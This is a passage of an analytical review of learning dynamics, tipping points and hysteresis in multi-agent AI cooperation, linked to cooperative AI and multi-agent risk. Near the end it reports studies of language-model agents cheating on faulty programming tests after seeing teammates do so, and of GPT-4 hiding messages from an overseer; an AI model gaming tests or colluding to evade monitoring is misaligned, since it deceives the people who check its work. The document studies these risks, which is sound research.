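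Groups are harder. In their two-state public goods game, k agents contribute to a pot that grows by a factor r_A in the prosperous state and r_B in the degraded one. The chance of degradation equals the fraction of defectors, and recovery requires everyone to cooperate. Cooperation in both states is stable only if

k < r_A + γ(r_A − r_B)

and γ(r_A − r_B) is at least 1. The simulations used r_A = 2.8, r_B = 1.2 and γ = 0.999, which gives a limit of about 4.4, so at most four agents per group. Without the threat of degradation, the limit would be 2.8. More patience can hardly raise it further, because γ cannot exceed 1. A group of 100 would need r_A above 50, meaning that each unit contributed produces more than 50 units of benefit. Concern for the future supports cooperation in this model, but it doesn't remove the obstacle of group size, since each member's influence on the environment shrinks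 as the group grows.

Barfuss and colleagues name five open strands of research:

- a theory of which details of a learning algorithm matter for the group
- the conditions under which tipping, hysteresis and similar phenomena occur
- the effect of cognitive abilities such as world models and theory of mind, and of random fluctuations in learning
- cooperation in large and diverse groups
- the features of an environment that help or hinder cooperation

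Geng and colleagues contribute most to the theory, because one criterion covers two families of algorithms and several mechanisms of cooperation. They also give explicit answers about fluctuations, group size and changing environments, though only for simple games. They did not test whether the stability conditions hold for neural networks, and their agents have no world models or theory of mind.

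### Thousands of learners

Mean-field methods make large populations manageable by replacing an agent's many partners with an average. In some versions, each agent responds to the overall distribution of a practically infinite population, and in others to the average action of its neighbours. Most of this work aims to prove that learning converges, and Barfuss and colleagues want to extend it to how cooperation arises during learning. Hu, Leung and colleagues (2020), in *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games*, derived a single equation for a whole population of independent learners and checked it against simulations with several learning methods. According to Goll and colleagues, a 2022 successor for Q-learning accounts for how often agents try each action, but only for γ = 0, where agents ignore future rewards.

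An average can also hide what individuals do. In *Sociodynamics of Reinforcement Learning*, Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame (2026) simulated 200,000 learners, paired at random for one-shot games. Some followed a plain learning rule, and others used opponent-learning awareness, anticipating how their partner was about to learn. In the stag hunt, the plain learners ended up with the safe, uncooperative option, as a single agent training against itself had done, while those with opponent-learning awareness all came to cooperate.

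The small model failed in the game of Hawk-Dove, where two aggressive players hurt each other and an aggressive player exploits a peaceful one. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a plain learner training against itself settled on a mixture of the two actions. The population reached the same average, but it split into agents that were nearly always aggressive and others that were nearly always peaceful. With opponent-learning awareness, an agent training against itself chose aggression 70% of the time, but the population's average was different.

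The averages matched the equilibrium only because the agents met at random. Bouteiller and colleagues note that each fixed pair would end up with one aggressive and one peaceful partner. Simulations by McAvoy and colleagues, which reshuffled partners, provide similar evidence. Equations for two agents can therefore be misleading about a population even when they describe each pair correctly.

*A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes Q-learners that play public goods games in overlapping groups and observe their neighbours. As the return on contributions changes, cooperation jumps between none and a moderate level, and again between a moderate and a high level. This supports the expectation that critical transitions can also occur in larger groups, at least for agents that keep a simple table of values.

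### Complicated environments and neural networks

Deep MARL, in which agents use neural networks to choose actions or estimate their values, is the harder test. A network can change its estimates for actions the agent has not tried, because the same weights affect many estimates. This could shorten the long metastable phases that Goll and colleagues found, or create new ones.

Sequential social dilemmas, such as the apple-gathering game, are a natural setting for testing the equations' predictions. Leibo and colleagues' 2017 experiments compared agents trained under different conditions, which can't show whether a group's past affects its present behaviour. Researchers still develop such environments, including *SocialJax* (2025) and *OpenSocialJax* (2026). Barfuss and colleagues propose reducing these environments to a few significant states so that the equations could be compared with the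 full simulation.

The recent evidence is suggestive but indirect. *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics of Network Vaccination and Hysteresis* (2025) reports hysteresis among Q-learners deciding whether to get vaccinated as the cost changes, but only when they explore little. This agrees with the role of exploration in the tipping example. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) shows that enough exploration stabilises actor-critic learning, and also identifies a chaotic regime. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports hysteresis in groups of AI agents, but the hysteresis comes from conformity, and the agents' weights don't change.

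Zheng and colleagues describe a neural-network model in which raising the discount factor enlarged clusters of cooperators until everyone cooperated. The effect is in the same direction as in the tipping example, but it is not evidence of hysteresis. *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that abrupt shifts and oscillations are routine during MARL training. But these shifts aren't necessarily critical transitions, because they can happen without any change in a parameter.

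A non-exhaustive search of the literature found no demonstration of hysteresis in cooperation among deep reinforcement learners, so the claim that it is "highly likely" is still a conjecture for these systems. A direct test would train one group in the apple-gathering game, slow the regrowth of apples until aggression spread, and then speed it up again while the same agents kept learning. If there were hysteresis, the agents would keep fighting at regrowth rates where a group that started out peaceful stayed peaceful. The experimenters would have to hold each rate for a long time, because agents that are merely slow to correct old estimates would look the same at first.

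## What the approach offers cooperative AI and the study of multi-agent risk

Barfuss and colleagues say very little about the dangers of AI. They place MARL research on cooperation within cooperative AI, hope to help researchers design "more cooperative algorithms and environments", and treat large language models only as a research tool. They do not discuss accidents, misuse or AI systems that escape human control, so the links between their model and AI risk come from other authors or are inferences.

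Dafoe and colleagues outlined the cooperative AI research programme in 2020. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the study of how to build AI systems that help solve cooperation problems among people, among machines, or between the two. Some methods let agents reward one another for helpful behaviour, while others train an agent to influence what its partners learn. In early 2025, these methods worked only for fairly simple learners and had not carried over to agents built on language models.

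A third approach gives agents cooperative dispositions, such as a dislike of unequal outcomes. Hammond and colleagues include caring more about future rewards among these dispositions, and cite the 2020 paper behind the two-agent example. In that example, raising γ from 0.75 to 0.80 lowers the probability of cooperation that two similar agents need at the start from 0.615 to 0.40. Solving the Bellman equations by hand shows that a payment of about 0.21 for each contribution of 5 would lower it just as far, with γ left at 0.75. A designer could therefore use basins to compare the two methods on one scale. But developers cannot always adjust an agent's objectives, especially when competing firms build the agents.

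### Three kinds of failure and seven risk factors

The report that Hammond and colleagues wrote for the Cooperative AI Foundation is not independent confirmation that the approach is useful, because four of its 44 authors co-wrote the PNAS paper. Lewis Hammond led the report, Barfuss led its section on destabilising dynamics, and Edward Hughes and Joel Leibo co-led the section on conflict. Barfuss's section cites the PNAS paper, which was then forthcoming.

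The report distinguishes three kinds of failure. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but choose incompatible ways of reaching it. For example, the researchers trained one model on American driving rules and another on Indian ones, and the two blocked an ambulance in 31 of 40 simulations. Models without this training blocked it in 2 of 40. In conflict, agents with different goals miss an outcome that would be better for some and worse for none. An earlier benchmark tested 15 language models on managing shared fisheries, pastures and pollution, and the best model kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete.

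Seven risk factors can lead to these failures:

- information asymmetries: some agents know things that others do not
- network effects: small changes in agents or their connections alter the whole network's behaviour
- selection pressures: training, developers and users favour undesirable traits
- destabilising dynamics: agents that adapt to one another produce feedback loops or unpredictable behaviour
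- commitment and trust: agents cannot make credible promises, or can make credible threats
- emergent agency: a group acquires goals or abilities that no member has
- multi-agent security: groups of agents create new opportunities for attack

### What tipping points and basins add

Destabilising dynamics are the closest match. Hammond and colleagues treat the strategies of adaptive agents as variables that change according to learning rules, as CRLD do. Their examples include learners that cycle for ever, chaos that becomes more common as groups grow, and phase transitions, another name for critical transitions. They also describe the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that trading algorithms contributed to the crash but did not cause it.

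One of their proposals is that regulators could require a pause, or a return to earlier strategies, when a system leaves a safe range. Because of hysteresis, these two remedies can have very different effects. Suppose two learners in the worked example cooperate at γ = 0.75 until a temporary fall in γ tips them into defection. Restoring γ does not bring cooperation back, and neither does a pause, because the pair resumes learning from where it stopped. Restoring the earlier strategies works if both agents again cooperate with probability above about 0.615.

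Selection pressures act more slowly, through developers and users who keep some agents and drop others. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which language models played a repeated social dilemma over several generations, and later agents could inherit successful strategies. Cooperation stayed at around 80–90% among Claude agents, started near 70% and declined among GPT-4 agents, and often fell below 60% among Gemini agents.

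Such an experiment shows where each population went from its own starting point, while a basin calculation gives the number of cooperators a population needs at the start for cooperation to spread. In the stag hunt with R = 4, T = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, if a share x of the population cooperates, cooperators earn 4x and defectors earn 3x + (1 − x), so cooperators earn more only if x is above one half. If users switch to whichever agents earn more, a cooperative agent that a company launches into a market of defectors will fail, even though everyone would gain if all users switched to cooperative agents together.

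Some network effects involve no threshold. Errors accumulated when Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles, and the share of factual questions that it could still answer correctly fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite.

Basins are more relevant to another of their concerns, that most agents may run on a few underlying models. Copies of one model start out alike, so at γ = 0.75, an update that lowered every copy's initial probability of cooperating from 0.65 to 0.60 would send every pair into defection. In a varied population, the same update would change the outcome only for pairs near the boundary between basins.

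The approach fits emergent agency less well. Hammond and colleagues worry that groups of AI agents could acquire dangerous goals or abilities that no single agent has, much as a termite colony builds a mound that no single termite could build. They call this speculative and give no case study. Hysteresis does give a group a memory of past conditions that its members lack. Researchers could also measure how large a disturbance a group recovers from, as a rough test of whether it behaves as if it had a goal, but a marble at the bottom of a bowl would pass that test too. Equations with a fixed list of actions also cannot represent a group that acquires a new ability.

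### Experiments with groups of language models

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested directly for tipping. They repeatedly paired agents at random from a population of 24 copies of the same model. Each agent chose a name from a list, gaining 100 points if the two names matched and losing 50 if they did not. Each had access to its own last five interactions but was not told that it belonged to a larger group. When the list had ten names, populations of three of the four models tested settled on one name within about 15 rounds.

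The researchers then took populations that had agreed on one of two names and added committed agents that always used the other. Once there were enough committed agents, the whole population switched. The share needed ranged from 2%, or about one agent in 48, to 67%, depending on the model and on which name was established. An earlier experiment with people found a threshold of about 25%.

This is tipping, but it does not test hysteresis because the committed agents stayed in place. The results suggest that most switches would last if those agents were removed. After a switch, the other agents remember only the new name, as they would if they had agreed on it from the beginning, and Ashery and colleagues found that established conventions normally last. Llama 3.1 would be an exception when the switch was to the weaker name, because its populations abandoned that name without outside pressure.

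In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, the researchers ran the missing test, using opinions instead of names. They repeatedly picked one of 50 agents, told it what all the others thought, and asked it to choose between two opinions. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds. For nearly all models and topics, the probability of choosing the first opinion followed one curve:

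P(m) = ½(1 + tanh[β(m + h)])

Here m is the balance of opinion, from −1 if everyone holds the second opinion to 1 if everyone holds the first. β is the strength of conformity, not the intensity of choice as in the learning equations, and h is the model's own bias. A majority against the bias can last if conformity is strong enough. Solving for the limit by hand shows that this is impossible when β is 1 or less. For such a majority to last, the bias must be smaller than about 0.27 at β = 2 and about 0.43 at β = 3. For the model Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of about 100 pairs of opinions met this condition.

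To look for hysteresis, the researchers added stubborn agents that never changed their opinion and later removed them. With 35 stubborn agents, a group of 50 moved from favouring "gender self-identification" to favouring "biological sex classification", and kept the new view after the stubborn agents were removed. When the topic was renewable versus non-renewable energy, the group returned to its original view even after exposure to 225 stubborn agents. Raising and lowering the number of stubborn agents step by step produced a full hysteresis loop on the first topic.

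These results show both tipping and hysteresis, but they concern conformity of opinion, not cooperation. "Misalignment" here means only that a group holds the opposite of the view it would reach from an even start. The abstract refers to "small numbers of adversarial agents", but 35 against 50 is not a small number.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied more clearly harmful behaviour. Agents received programming problems with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. They were told not to write code to get round the test and to report any task they could not complete. Across 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most models cheated far more after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Seeing just one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna and from 9% to 86% for gpt-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated.

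This is contagion, and a rough calculation suggests that it has no tipping point. Suppose four gpt-4.1 agents see one another's latest work, and each cheats 9% of the time after seeing no cheating and 86% of the time after seeing at least one other agent cheat. Averaged over many such teams, the share of cheaters rises from 9% in the first round to 28%, 46% and 58% in the next three, and eventually settles near 86% whatever the starting point. Honesty has no basin of attraction in such a team, but it would have one if agents copied cheating only after seeing several others cheat.

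Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Agents saw the previous work of six neighbours. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but reached only 12% when planted honest agents posted warnings. On the next problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the networks showed no hysteresis.

Earlier events did have some lasting effect within individual conversations. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% cheated on the next, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When fresh agents took over with only the first agents' notes, 39% cheated.

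Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, found that groups can fail, but did not test for either effect. Ten copies of a model worked for 20 rounds on tasks that each required four pieces of information, which other agents often held. Sharing was free, and every agent had instructions to maximise the group's total revenue. Ideal play completed 204 tasks. OpenAI's o3 completed 34 (17% of the ideal), while the weaker o3-mini completed 103 (50%). The best of the eight models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 79%.

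The researchers then automated one half of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request, o3 reached 95% of the ideal, which shows that it could do its own tasks. When software made the requests and o3 only had to answer them, it reached 15%. Across the eight models, all from 2025, there was no clear relationship between capability and cooperation, so the fact that o3 cooperated less than the less capable o3-mini does not show that capability reduces cooperation.

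An agent gained nothing by withholding information, so this was not a social dilemma. A learner that considered only its own immediate rewards would have no reason to move towards or away from sharing, and even a small bonus would move it towards sharing. A bonus worth 10% of a task for each piece shared did nearly triple o3's output, to about 100 tasks. But the agents were not learning from rewards, so the agreement with the equations is only suggestive. To test for tipping and hysteresis, Yadav and colleagues would have had to raise the bonus gradually and then withdraw it while the same agents kept playing.

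### Agents that do not learn from rewards

None of these language models learned the way CRLD describe. A deployed model usually has fixed weights and adapts mainly to its context, without a reward-prediction error to change its strategy. It also has no known discount factor, so the thresholds from the two-agent example cannot predict what it will do.

This is a good reason not to apply the learning equations directly, but tipping and hysteresis do not depend on them. Both can arise when agents make one another more likely to behave in the same way, as the opinion experiment showed with fixed weights and no individual memory. The curve in that experiment has the same mathematical form as the soft-max rule for two actions, with 2β(m + h) replacing the intensity of choice times the difference in estimated value. Researchers can measure such a curve by showing a model different majorities, then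 calculate which outcomes are stable.

Researchers would lose some predictive power if they used curves measured from prompts. In CRLD, behaviour follows from the rewards, so a researcher can calculate what a fine or a bonus will do before anyone introduces it. A curve measured from prompts describes one model's response to one kind of situation, so researchers would have to measure it again if either changed.

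Learning from rewards could still matter over longer periods. Vaid leaves open whether an accepted cheat that enters a shared memory or a training set would cause lasting misalignment. If developers trained each new version of a model on rewards from its predecessors' joint work, the agents would act on fixed strategies for a long time before revising them. Barfuss expects the equations to apply in this situation, among others.

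### When cooperation harms outsiders

Two petrol stations that both keep their prices high are cooperating at their customers' expense. The stations face a prisoner's dilemma in which keeping prices high is cooperation and undercutting is defection. German stations began to adopt adaptive pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Hammond and colleagues cite research which found that adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% across all markets with competition. They consider this strong evidence that the algorithms had learned to collude. A program that learns from profits can arrive at high prices even if its developers never intended or instructed it to collude.

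Collusion could also defeat safety methods in which one AI system checks another. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Motwani and colleagues in which GPT-4 sent hidden messages past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time. A large cooperative basin would be dangerous in such cases because the agents would return to colluding after most disruptions. With hysteresis, a temporary shortage of competitors could also raise prices and leave them high after the shortage ended.

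Barfuss and colleagues define collective cooperative intelligence by a group's common welfare, so applying the definition requires deciding who belongs to the group. If customers count as members, cooperation that keeps prices high fails Barfuss's stricter test, which requires that nobody end up worse off. But basin size, the proposed measure of collective intelligence, does not include harm to outsiders, so a safety assessment would need to measure that separately.

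Regulators could use the same methods to make harmful cooperation less stable. Hammond and colleagues mention coarser price steps, separate learning for each firm and intervention during learning, all of which researchers have tested only in narrow economic settings. A basin analysis would show whether such a measure makes collusion harder to reach or only delays it. If the collusion showed hysteresis, the regulator would need to know how far to push prices down, and for how long, so that the algorithms would keep competing after the intervention ended.
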